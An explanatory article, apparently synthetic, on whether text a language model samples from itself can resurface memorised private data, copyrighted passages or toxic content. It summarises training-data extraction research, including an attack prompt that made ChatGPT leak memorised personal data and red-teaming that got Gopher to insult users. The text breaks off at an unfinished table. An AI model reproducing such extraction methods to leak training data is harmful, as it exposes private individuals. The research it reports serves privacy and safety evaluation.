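# Whether text a language model generates from its own weights can resurface harmful content it already encodes

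## What does it mean for a model to "already encode" harmful content?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Training on a vast collection of documents sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. These weights can encode abuse, stereotypes, private details and deliberately planted material along with grammar and facts. Developers now use such models to write data, called synthetic data, as well as to answer questions. Self-generated text is synthetic data that a developer samples from a model and then uses on that same model. This text can reproduce harmful material that the model learned in training.

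In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) proposed a way to compress a model by quantization (storing its weights with fewer bits) or pruning (removing some of them). Both procedures need calibration data, a small set of texts that a developer runs through the model to show which weights matter most. In self-calibration, the model writes these texts itself. The researchers concede that the texts may contain "material that is problematic", but think they are "unlikely to introduce new safety issues in the compressed model", because problematic content can appear in the generated text only if the original model's weights already encoded it.

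This claim is hedged with "unlikely" and concerns only the compressed model. It rests on reasoning alone, since the accompanying experiments measure accuracy on language tasks. But the reasoning isn't specific to compression. If it holds, it should hold whenever a developer feeds a model's text back to that model, which makes the meaning of "encoded" important.

### How weights become text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair"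 or "moon". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

Temperature is a setting that makes the choice more or less adventurous. It divides the scores before the softmax:

$$P(w) = \frac{\exp(u_w/t)}{\sum_{v}\exp(u_v/t)}$$

Here $u_w$ is the score of token $w$ and $t$ is the temperature. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, the highest-scoring token rises to 87% and the lowest falls below 2%. At temperature 2, the probabilities are about 51%, 31% and 19%. As the temperature approaches zero, the program picks the highest-scoring token every time, which researchers call greedy decoding.

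The way tokens are chosen during generation can determine whether a stored passage appears, even though it doesn't change the weights. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, reproduced the next 36 tokens but got the following one wrong because the correct token ranked second. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at each step produced the full 50-token continuation with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries.

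Williams and colleagues give the model only the token that marks the beginning of a text, because they reason that any prompt would make the sample less like the training data they want it to resemble. Sampling from a start token alone, or from an empty chat template, is unprompted generation. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, had sampled this way from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to find training text in its output. In one variant, they lowered the temperature from 10 to 1 over the first 20 tokens. The high initial temperature produced varied openings. Lowering it mattered because a model that keeps sampling at a high temperature will probably depart from a memorised passage even after producing its beginning.

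The stage of training matters too. The first and longest stage produces a base model, which is a raw text predictor. Post-training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents an open model family whose post-training consists of supervised training on example answers, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen models neutral openings such as "Actually," and left out the chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's turn from the assistant's. The output covered 123 well-populated subject categories. With the template, the models often asked briefly what the user wanted.

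An assistant retains what its base model absorbed, even when it asks a polite question. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, which at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. They then found a prompt that made it stop responding like a chat assistant and output training text. They concluded that the alignment techniques of the time do not eliminate memorisation. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares six base models with their post-trained versions, likewise locates the effect of post-training in how models "read out what they represent".

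### Passages, associations and tendencies

A model's weights do not store documents as separate files. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build a model typically cannot identify which numbers store a given sentence. It is easier to sort the stored content into three kinds, based on what the model outputs.

A memorised passage is the clearest example of encoded content. GPT-2 can reproduce the entire MIT licence, a standard free-software notice that appears thousands of times in its training data.

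A model can learn to associate two items without depending on any one sentence. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "My address is 1 Main Street, San Francisco CA", it continued with 94107, a correct zip code for the city. The same kind of association could link a private person's name to their home address. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) defines personal data in a model as a triple of person, property and value that the model has learned well enough for someone to recover it.

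A general tendency is a pattern across many outputs. It can be harmless, as in Kwon and Zou's samples, where OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27.1% of the time, while Meta's Llama models leaned towards literature. Stereotyping has the same form. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko varied the names in their prompts and found that names associated with white men drew the most favourable predictions, while those associated with Black women drew unfavourable ones. A tendency has no specific passage to search for, and someone who reads the outputs one at a time may find each of them unobjectionable.

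It can be hard to tell whether a model has memorised an email address or guessed it, because many addresses follow a pattern such as first name, dot, last name. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (2022) reported that GPT-Neo completed up to 8.80% of the email addresses in one test, including some that broke the usual patterns, and attributed this to memorisation. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, are sceptical of such results. Across 32 languages, they measured how much of each address the prompt already revealed, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.90 for addresses their largest model recovered and 0.50 for those it missed, and recoveries fell to nearly zero when they kept only prompts that had little overlap with the address. Models probably both memorise and guess, since guessing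 does not easily explain the addresses that broke the usual patterns, and the two studies used different models and data. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) notes more generally that a model that has learned a template can reproduce a sequence perfectly even if the sequence never appeared in training.

"Already encoded" has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the weights gave the output some probability before anyone sampled it. This is true of every possible string, because the softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. On the strong reading, the weights held this particular passage or fact. The strong reading is well founded for a long verbatim passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) calls the inference from extraction to storage uncontroversial, and quotes Cooper and Grimmelmann's remark that a model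 is not "a magical portal" to information from elsewhere. The strong reading can be false for a newly composed insult, or for an address that the model guessed from a naming convention, where the weights held what the model needed to produce the text but not the text itself.

### Showing that a passage is inside

A model has memorised a specific passage of its training data if it can reproduce that passage exactly or nearly so. Extraction means getting the passage out by sampling or querying the model. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) places memorisation at the back end, as a property of the model, and extraction at the front end, in the model's response to a prompt.

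A model can reproduce training text without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose testing the model on similar text that it cannot have seen, for comparison. They gave OLMo 2 32B, a base model with public training data, 50-token openings from Wikipedia. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages from after the training cutoff, so predictability could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and about 0.04%, so long matches are rarer but much better evidence of memorisation.

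Membership inference approaches the matter from the other side: it takes a text and guesses whether the training data contained it. A basic version uses perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

which is low when the model finds each of the $n$ tokens $x_i$ easy to predict. Low perplexity suggests that the model has met the text before. It also suggests "I love you" repeated many times over, a false alarm that Carlini and colleagues ran into. They got better results by comparing the score with that of a smaller model or an ordinary file compressor. For texts containing email addresses, Luo and colleagues found that eight such tests performed close to chance, so a negative result from one of them is weak comfort.

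Definitions of memorisation also differ in what a person must type to get a passage out. Nasr and colleagues call a passage discoverably memorised if the model completes it when prompted with the words that precede it in the training data. They call it extractably memorised if someone without access to that data can construct a prompt that produces it. Unprompted generation is more restrictive still, because the model must first produce the opening words itself. Suppose a model continues an opening correctly nine times in ten, but produces that opening only once in a billion samples. Anyone who has the opening can easily recover the passage, but sampling from a start token will almost never produce it.

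### Four questions inside the argument

The argument that generated text is safe because the model already encodes its content conflates four questions that can have different answers: whether the weights hold the content, how accessible it is (how likely it is to appear in ordinary output), whether using the generated text changes that accessibility, and who else receives the text.

A model can store content that it is very unlikely to generate. Cooper and colleagues scored *The Da Vinci Code* passage by passage on Llama 3.1 70B, using a later book by the same author to set the threshold for memorisation. By that measure the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 tries, each prompted with the 50 tokens that precede the passage in the book. Passages near the threshold would need about $3\times10^{21}$ tries. Models can also encode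 facts that they rarely or never state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions to three models, sampled 1,000 answers to each, and trained a simple classifier to recognise right answers from the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in any of its samples.

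Courts have disagreed over whether a model contains what it can produce. In November 2025 a Munich court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the photographs at issue. Lemley and Cooper expect that, under American law, a model will count as containing a copy only where the copy is easy to extract, which would in effect make storage depend on accessibility.

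Accessibility also depends on how much text a developer generates. If a passage has probability $p$ of appearing in one sample, it appears at least once in $n$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If a passage turns up once in 100,000 texts, a calibration set of 128 texts, the size Williams and colleagues used, has about a 0.13% chance of containing it, while a training set of a million texts will almost certainly contain it, probably several times.

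The argument leaves out the effect of using the text. Even if a model already encodes a passage, its likelihood of producing that passage can change, and developers use generated text in three ways that could each make a difference. In calibration, a compression method uses the text to estimate which weights matter most, so the text might influence which stored content survives. In further training, a developer adjusts the model's weights to make its own generated text more probable. With unlimited unfiltered samples at temperature 1, these adjustments would cancel out on average, but real datasets are finite and usually filtered. In training another model, the text may introduce content that the other model never encoded.

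The argument doesn't cover this last use, because "already encoded" then describes another model's weights. The practice is also common. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the preference tuning of Olmo 3 used 125,000 pairs of answers in which one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models wrote the preferred answer and a much smaller Qwen3 model wrote the rejected one. When a developer publishes a synthetic dataset, people can also read a private address in it without querying the model that generated it.

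## How much memorised and private text appears without a prompt?

Carlini and colleagues ran the experiment that started this research, using GPT-2. They generated three sets of 200,000 samples, with 256 tokens in each sample. They generated two sets without a prompt, one by ordinary sampling after the start token and the other by sampling with a temperature that started high and fell. For the third, they prompted the model with 5 to 10 tokens of text from the web.

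The researchers could not check 600,000 samples by hand, so they used membership inference to choose which to check. They ranked each of the three sets of samples in six ways, one of which used perplexity alone. They picked 100 of the top 1,000 samples in each of the 18 rankings, leaving out near-duplicates, which gave 1,800 candidates. They searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI then checked the candidates against GPT-2's training data.

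Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 contained memorised text. Of these, 331 came from the unprompted sets and 273 from the set with web openings. Most of the text was unremarkable, such as news, error logs, licences and forum posts. But 46 candidates named individuals in text other than news, and 32 included contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. The counts of names and contact details cover all three sets, so some of these details may have come from samples with a web opening.

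The one-third rate doesn't apply to GPT-2's output as a whole, because the candidates came from the top of rankings designed to find memorised text. Some of those rankings still did badly, with perplexity alone finding 9 memorised samples in 100 for ordinary unprompted sampling. Nobody checked the remaining 598,200 samples, so the experiment showed that a model can output private contact details nobody asked for, but not how often. Carlini and colleagues also found at least one memorised passage among 1,000 unranked GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published.

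### From hand counts to rates

Measuring how often memorised text appears means checking every sample against a searchable copy of the training data. Nasr and colleagues built a searchable index, using nine terabytes of web text as a stand-in where a developer had not released its training data. They counted output as memorised if at least 50 consecutive tokens appeared verbatim in the index. To set that threshold, they found that news articles written later than the indexed text shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens with it, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe.

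Researchers generated a billion tokens from each of 17 models whose weights anyone can download. Each sample began with five random tokens from Wikipedia, so the generation was nearly unprompted. The share of output tokens that belonged to a memorised stretch of text ranged from 0.031% for the smallest model in Meta's OPT family to 1.438% for RedPajama 7B. Larger models usually copied more than smaller ones in the same family. In Meta's first LLaMA family, for example, the share rose from 0.294% at 7 billion parameters to 0.789% at 65 billion.

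GPT-Neo 6B kept producing new memorised text as sampling continued. Its first billion tokens of output contained about 590,000 distinct 50-token strings from its training data, and 500 billion tokens contained over 30 million. (One long copied passage contains many overlapping strings of this length, so these are not counts of separate passages.) Even so, sampling missed most of the memorised passages that Nasr and colleagues checked. Of about 5,000 passages that the model could complete when given their real openings, only about 35% appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output.

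When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a few random tokens and continue, 0.02% of its output tokens were part of memorised text. With the prompt that pushed it out of its chat style, they collected over 10,000 unique strings of training text for about $200 of queries. Of 15,000 outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised personal data. Among the outputs that seemed to contain such data, the data was real in 85.8%. The outputs also included sexually explicit text, particularly when the prompt contained an explicit word.

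These figures come from an attack on one model in 2023, so they aren't rates for ordinary use. OpenAI knew about the attack before publication. For generated datasets, it matters more that the strings rarely repeated. ChatGPT emitted over 93% of them only once and about 4% twice, so a few thousand outputs would have given a very incomplete picture of what the model could produce.

Testing through the chat interface would also have understated how much text the model had memorised. When the researchers gave ChatGPT the beginnings of the 1,000 longest strings they had extracted, it completed only 3.5% correctly. A related OpenAI model with less chat training completed 75%.

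### Why a small check misses rare passages

An overall rate says little about any single passage. Hayes and colleagues address this with probabilistic extraction, which measures how likely a model is to reproduce a passage instead of recording a yes or no after one attempt. By the earlier formula, $1-(1-q)^n$, with $q$ as the passage's probability in one sample, a person who wants a probability $P$ of seeing it needs

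$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-q)}$$

samples. Nobody has to generate thousands of texts to find $q$, because the token probabilities give it directly. Hayes and colleagues tested the shortcut on 250 passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each with Pythia 6.9B, and the observed frequencies matched the predicted ones. Their samples began with the real opening of each passage. The same arithmetic applies to an empty prompt, but $q$ is then usually far smaller.

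Pythia 12B reproduced the passage with a probability of 16.2%, so four tries give a better-than-even chance of generating it and 17 tries give a 95% chance. For a passage with a probability of one in 100,000, reaching the same chances takes about 69,000 and 300,000 tries respectively. A low probability can still be evidence that the model has stored a passage. Lemley and Cooper regard one success in 1,000 attempts with the same prompt as strong evidence of memorisation in the tests that Cooper's team ran, since a long passage would almost never appear that often by chance.

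Private details are a harder case because a model may hold many of them, each with a tiny probability of appearing. Suppose a model has memorised the contact details of 1,000 people, and each person's details have a one in ten million chance of appearing in any one sample. A developer who reads 500 samples has about a 5% chance of seeing anyone's details. In a dataset of a million samples, about 95 of the 1,000 people will appear, roughly 90 of them only once. This is close to the pattern in the ChatGPT strings. A second million samples would also expose about 95 people, of whom only about one in ten would have appeared in the first million.

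Finding no private details in a small sample is weak evidence that a large dataset has none. If a developer finds none in 500 random samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a dataset of a million samples would contain about 6,000 texts with private details.

### A calibration set as an example

*Amplifying Training Data Exposure through Fine-Tuning with Pseudo-Labeled Memberships* (2024) gives figures that allow a rough estimate of how often a small calibration set would contain memorised text. The paper is mainly about what further training does to a model, but Oh, Ahn and colleagues first measured six OPT models as released. They gave each model an empty prompt, generated 100,000 samples of 256 tokens, and searched ten of OPT's training datasets for matches of 50 tokens or more. Between 97 and 207 samples per 100,000 contained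 such a match.

These matches are fairly good evidence of memorisation because the prompt was empty. Cooper and colleagues point out that a capable model can copy text from its prompt whether or not it trained on that text, but here it had nothing to copy.

A standard calibration set has 128 texts of 2,048 tokens each, or 262,144 tokens in total. This is as much text as 1,024 of the OPT samples. For OPT-13B, with 193 matches per 100,000 samples, the expected number of matches is

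$$1{,}024 \times 0.00193 \approx 2,$$

and the chance of at least one is $1-(1-0.00193)^{1024}$, or about 86%. The same calculation for all six models gives:

| Model | Samples with a match, per 100,000 | Expected matches in a calibration set | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 101 | 1.0 | 64% |
| OPT-350M | 207 | 2.1 | 88% |
| OPT-1.3B | 97 | 1.0 | 63% |
| OPT-2.7B | 127 | 1.3 | 73% |
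| OPT-6.7B | 145 | 1.5 | 77% |
| OPT-13B | 193 | 2.0 | 86% |

So a calibration set that one of these models wrote for itself would more likely than not contain verbatim training data. That text would not necessarily be harmful. In the GPT-2 experiment, 16 of the 604 memorised examples (2.6%) contained a private individual's contact details. If the same share applied to OPT-13B, about one calibration set in 20 would contain such details, and a dataset of a million 256-token samples would contain around 50 cases. The share might differ for OPT-13B, because the 2.6% comes from another model and from samples that researchers had ranked and selected.

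The estimate also assumes that the samples are independent and that developers sample their calibration texts as Oh and colleagues did, choosing each token from the 40 most likely and never repeating a three-token sequence within a sample. Choosing only likely tokens probably helps a model stay on a memorised passage, but the ban on repetition would interrupt some boilerplate. The search also left out two of OPT's twelve training datasets, so it will have missed some matches.

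Text length is another problem, because only the opening of a 2,048-token text follows an empty prompt. After that the model is continuing its own writing, so the text can't be treated as eight separate unprompted samples. In *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied two small model families with public training data, SmolLM and SmolLM2. They searched the full training collection for the passages closest in meaning to each output, and compared the similarity scores with those of human-written text from outside the collection. In unprompted output, similarity to the training data fell as they looked at longer stretches, from 50 tokens up to 500, with a small exception at the longest lengths for the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 models. If literal copying declines in the same way, the table overstates the number of matches in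 a calibration set. But similarity of meaning is a looser measure than copying, so this result only hints at the direction of the error.

### What newer models produce

Davydov and colleagues also compared unprompted output with continuations of real documents, for which they gave the models 1,000 tokens of context. In both model families, the unprompted output was closer in meaning to the training data than the continuations were. SmolLM's continuations were about as close to that data as new human writing is. The researchers reason that context narrows the topic, while a model without it samples directly from the patterns it learned in training.

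Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, looked for literal copying in larger and more recent models. They tested Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text; DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training mostly on Danish; and the base version of Olmo 3 32B. They checked every output against the models' training data, which is public. For each setting they collected 10,000 samples of up to 256 tokens. Some samples had no prompt, some continued ordinary sentences that do not occur in the training data, and some continued the first 50 tokens of real training documents, which is the standard extraction test.

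Ordinary sentences led to little copying. The longest stretch an output shared with the training data averaged 13 to 18 tokens after an ordinary sentence, compared with 25 to 32 after a real opening. At most 0.03% of samples after ordinary sentences were at least 50 tokens long and matched a training document throughout, compared with between 0.14% and 0.52% after real openings.

In three of the four combinations of model and training collection, the models copied about as much without a prompt as they did after real openings, or more. For Olmo 3, the average score for near-verbatim reproduction of the matched training documents was 0.025 without a prompt and 0.009 with real openings. The scores were nearly equal for the other two of these three combinations. This is surprising because a real opening should be the most direct cue. A possible explanation is that the real openings came from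 randomly chosen documents, most of which the model had probably not memorised, whereas a model without a prompt can begin with the openings that were most common in its training data. Most of the copied text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in that data.

For self-calibration, Williams and colleagues leave out the prompt so that the samples will resemble the training data. On this evidence, those samples will also copy more of the training data than text written in response to ordinary sentences does. The effect on privacy is less clear, because a home address that appears once in the training data is much less likely to come out in any given sample than a harmless licence that appears thousands of times. Barmina and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely text, so output at temperature 1 might contain less copying.

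Personal material appears in current models' output, although its origin is harder to establish. Among the 256,000 samples that Kwon and Zou collected with neutral openings and no chat template, some of the text from Meta's Llama models broke down into repeated phrases, including working links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. A working link does not prove memorisation, since a made-up username can happen to belong to a real person, though the link may trouble that person either way. Kwon and Zou cut each sample off where the repetition began, and a developer who does the same would remove many of these links. Repetition of this kind affected 1.9% of samples from the DeepSeek models and 10.3% from Alibaba's Qwen models.

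How much memorised text appears might also depend on how the model generates text. Diffusion language models fill in blanks over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, found that these models leaked much less personal data than ordinary models. But the tests supplied the text that came before each piece of personal data, so they don't show how the two compare without a prompt.

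### Reciting the post-training data

The experiments so far mostly concern text from the first stage of training. In post-training, an assistant also trains on example conversations and practice problems, which its developer may regard as valuable or confidential. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) extracted this material by giving a model only the chat template markers that open a user's turn. The model then wrote the user's question and the answer. Developers normally introduce the chat template during post-training, so its markers appear mainly alongside post-training data.

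Barbero and colleagues tested OLMo 2 13B, whose post-training data is public and includes 939,000 examples for supervised training. They first compared outputs with these examples using string matching, which counts the character edits that separate two texts. Almost none of 100,000 outputs reached 90% similarity, the usual standard for memorisation. They then used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. With a strict similarity cut-off of 0.95, this method found far more memorisation in a million outputs. They conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the data they could extract by at least a factor of ten.

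In one of their examples, OLMo 2 wrote an arithmetic question that also appears in its training data, with nearly the same worked solution but most of the multiple-choice options changed. String matching gave the pair a score of about 0.70, well under the cut-off, while the embedding score was 0.986. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) notes that most extraction research looks for exact matches. Such research would not count this case.

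The right measure depends on the kind of content. Exact matching works fairly well for private details such as phone numbers, because a number with two wrong digits is no longer that person's. But it misses paraphrased medical histories and reworded confidential documents, which can still do harm. Embedding scores can catch paraphrases, but they can also flag text that isn't memorised. Barbero and colleagues chose their cut-off by inspecting examples, and a newly written maths problem can score highly just because such problems follow a common form. A comparison with similar text the model cannot have seen, which Cooper and colleagues recommend, would help to distinguish memorisation from this kind of resemblance.

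The model also appears to have reproduced much of what was useful in the data. Barbero and colleagues generated about 930,000 examples in this way, filtered them lightly and used them to train a smaller base model, OLMo 2 7B. The resulting model performed about as well on most benchmarks as a version trained on the original examples, but was clearly worse at following instructions.

Models also retained some training questions from reinforcement learning, which the researchers had not expected because this method rewards good answers and does not directly train a model to repeat the questions. Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, trained this way on public maths problems, reproduced some of the questions word for word. This training raised the probability of some questions from about $10^{-11}$ to about $10^{-5}$. A question would then appear about once in 100,000 samples instead of once in a hundred billion,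 and 100,000 samples is within the range of an ordinary synthetic dataset.

The technique requires control over the chat template, which companies that offer a model only through their own service normally don't give users. A developer generating data from its own model has that control. The two standard ways to generate text without a prompt are to start from an empty template or from the start token alone, and the choice affects which training data appears in the output. In 1,000 samples of each kind from OLMo 2 13B, the average similarity to the closest post-training example was 0.892 with the template and 0.857 with the start token alone.

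### Passages that seem forgotten

All of these measurements describe a model at one moment. Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied how memorisation changes as training continues. They followed passages that two models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B, had been trained on only once. They excluded passages that a file compressor could shrink substantially, because repetitive text is easy to learn and seldom sensitive. They prompted versions of each model, saved at regular intervals during training, with 32 tokens of a passage and counted how many token edits separated the model's next 64 tokens from the original.

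Pythia never memorised most of the passages, and some of the others appeared memorised at some points in training but not at others. The model's output could be more than 50 edits away from the original passage in one saved version and fewer than 10 away in a later one, although it had not been trained on the passage again in between. Duan and colleagues suspected that the weights had encoded the passage all along, and that further training had only shifted them so that the model could reproduce it.

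To test this, they made 200 copies of the version that seemed to have forgotten, adding a small random number to every weight, and kept the best continuation from each set. This recovered many of the missing passages. It did not recover passages that the model had trained on but never memorised, or had not yet trained on, so the random changes were not creating the text by luck. Sampling 200 continuations from the unaltered model at each of four temperatures did not reliably recover the missing passages.

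The experiment used fairly small models and gave them the real opening of each passage, so it does not show that such passages would appear without a prompt. It does show a limit of checking by sampling. A developer who samples heavily and finds nothing has tested only one set of weights, and both compression and further training change the weights. A developer who still has the training data can run a better test by scoring that text directly, because the unaltered model assigned the hidden passages a noticeably higher probability than passages it had never memorised.

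## How often is unprompted text toxic or stereotyped?

To find toxic text, researchers use a classifier, a program that scores a text from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be toxic. A classifier can catch insults that a model composed itself, which a search for copied passages would miss. Most researchers have used Perspective API, a free service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

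### Why the worst score rises with more samples

Toxic text is rare, so an average score is a poor measure of it. Many researchers therefore report expected maximum toxicity, which *Aya Model* (2024) describes as the worst toxicity to expect from $k$ samples. They estimate it by drawing $k$ samples from a model, keeping the highest score, and averaging these maximums over many repetitions. They also report toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of the $k$ samples counts as toxic. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) describes a standard protocol with 25 samples per prompt.

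Suppose that 99% of a model's samples score 0.05 and the other 1% score 0.90. The average score is about 0.06, however many samples a researcher draws. But the maximum jumps from 0.05 to 0.90 as soon as one bad sample turns up, so its expected value is

$$0.05 + 0.85\,(1 - 0.99^k).$$

This gives 0.24 for 25 samples, 0.59 for 100 and 0.90 for 1,000. A model whose output is harmless 99% of the time can therefore have a high expected maximum, and two such figures are comparable only if $k$ is the same.

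### Early models without a prompt

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured the toxicity of unprompted text from GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL. CTRL has special start tokens that select a kind of text, so they tested it in a web mode and a Wikipedia mode. In each of the five tests, they generated 10,000 texts of up to 20 tokens from a start token alone. They then repeatedly drew smaller sets from these texts to see how the maximum toxicity score grew with the size of the set.

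It grew quickly. In all five tests the expected maximum passed 0.5 within 100 samples, and in most it passed 0.9 within 1,000. For GPT-2 it was 0.65 at 100 samples. The underlying rate sounds much less alarming. GPT-2 had a 33% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 unprompted samples, which implies that the probability for a single sample was

$$1-(1-0.33)^{1/25} \approx 0.016.$$

At 1.6%, about two of the 128 texts in a standard calibration set would open with something that the classifier considers toxic.

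Gehman and colleagues also scored the training data for toxicity. They found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus were toxic, as were 9.1% of sentences in a sample from the books used to train GPT-1. GPT-1's maximum toxicity score rose faster than GPT-2's, which fits the view that models pick up toxicity from their training data, although the two models differ in other ways too. GPT-2's corpus included at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on r/The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had restricted, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

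Sampling without a prompt doesn't seem to amplify the toxicity of the training text. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, reports that 0.8% of the training text scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 0.4% of unprompted samples from Gopher and 0.6% of samples from a version with 44 million parameters. This supports the defence of self-generated text on one narrow point, but the figures cover only the samples themselves, not the effects of using them for training or compression.

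### What a prompt changes

*RealToxicityPrompts* is better known for its prompted results. Gehman and colleagues gave models the first half of each of 100,000 sentences from web text and generated 25 continuations per opening. They measured toxicity probability, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in those 25 tries. For GPT-2, it was 48% with non-toxic openings and 88% with toxic ones.

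The openings were also far from typical. The researchers chose equal numbers of sentences from four bands of toxicity, so half of the full sentences were toxic, but only about 22,000 of the openings were. At least a third of the "non-toxic" openings must have come from toxic sentences. Some of them ended in phrases such as "full of", which make an obscenity more likely to follow.

The two modes of CTRL show how much the opening affects toxicity. Both use the same weights and differ only in the start token. Without a prompt, the Wikipedia mode had a much lower expected maximum toxicity than the web mode. When the prompt was a non-toxic half-sentence from the web, the gap nearly closed, with a toxicity probability of 44% for the Wikipedia mode and 50% for the web mode. The start token made toxic text less accessible, but these prompts undid most of that effect.

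### What current models write

Kwon and Zou provide the largest recent sample of nearly unprompted text, from models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters. They prompted the models with 36 neutral openings, ranging from a single punctuation mark to "This paper discusses". More than half of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models was about programming or mathematics, compared with 22.7% for Qwen and 19.9% for DeepSeek. Llama wrote more about literature (9.1%), psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Religious text made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's samples but less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions.

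These shares depend partly on the opening, since academic phrases led to more text about medicine and biology. They are also a poor measure of what a model has learned. GPT-OSS wrote about law in under 0.2% of samples, but Kwon and Zou note that it doesn't necessarily do worse than the other models on legal tests.

Across all the models, 6.8% of samples broke down into repetition. The repetition began after an average of about 3,000 characters for DeepSeek and 6,900 for GPT-OSS. A calibration text of 2,048 tokens is roughly 8,000 characters of English, so the repetition would often start before the text ended. Kwon and Zou also searched for social media accounts and email addresses and estimated their rate at 0.78% for Llama and 0.35% for Qwen. Many of the links were dead or invented.

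They did not measure toxicity. They read only a subset of their published samples and used a word list to remove some sensitive words, so they warn that the samples may still include offensive or stereotyped text. Because of this filtering, a toxicity count on the published samples could understate the toxicity of the models' original output.

*Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) scored Alpaca-GPT4 for toxicity. This synthetic dataset, widely used to train other models, pairs 52,002 prompts with responses from GPT-4. Only 13 pairs, or one in 4,000, scored above 0.5. The average score was 0.027 and the highest was 0.762. Creative writing averaged 0.036, twice the figure for coding questions, so a model that mostly writes code without a prompt will probably score as less toxic than one that writes fiction.

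The 13 cases came from prompts that either asked for abuse, such as "Generate an insult using alliteration", or asked innocent questions about language, such as for a word to replace "stupid". Answers to the innocent questions were not necessarily toxic. When the researchers wrote 20 more requests for insults in various literary styles, the responses averaged 0.478, although ChatGPT refused to aim an insult at an identifiable group. The low rate in the dataset therefore reflects what its prompts asked for as well as how GPT-4 behaves.

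### Why post-training lowers the rate

A model can become much less toxic without any change to its weights. DeepMind's researchers began each conversation with text telling Gopher to be respectful, polite and inclusive. Larger versions of the model had responded to toxic prompts with more toxicity than smaller ones, but with this text added, toxicity tended to fall slightly as size increased. Other researchers then used Gopher to generate hostile questions for the prompted model, and got it to insult the user and recite discriminatory jokes from its training data.

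Post-training changes the weights, but it can leave the same gap between what a model ordinarily writes and what a determined user can get it to write. It doesn't require the model to lose its ability to write abuse, and a model without that knowledge might be worse at recognising abuse.

Gehman and colleagues ran an early test of this on GPT-2. They trained it further on about 150,000 documents from either the least toxic 2% or the most toxic 2% of a web collection. They also tried a simpler method that blocks a list of offensive words without changing the weights. The table gives the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 samples.

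| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
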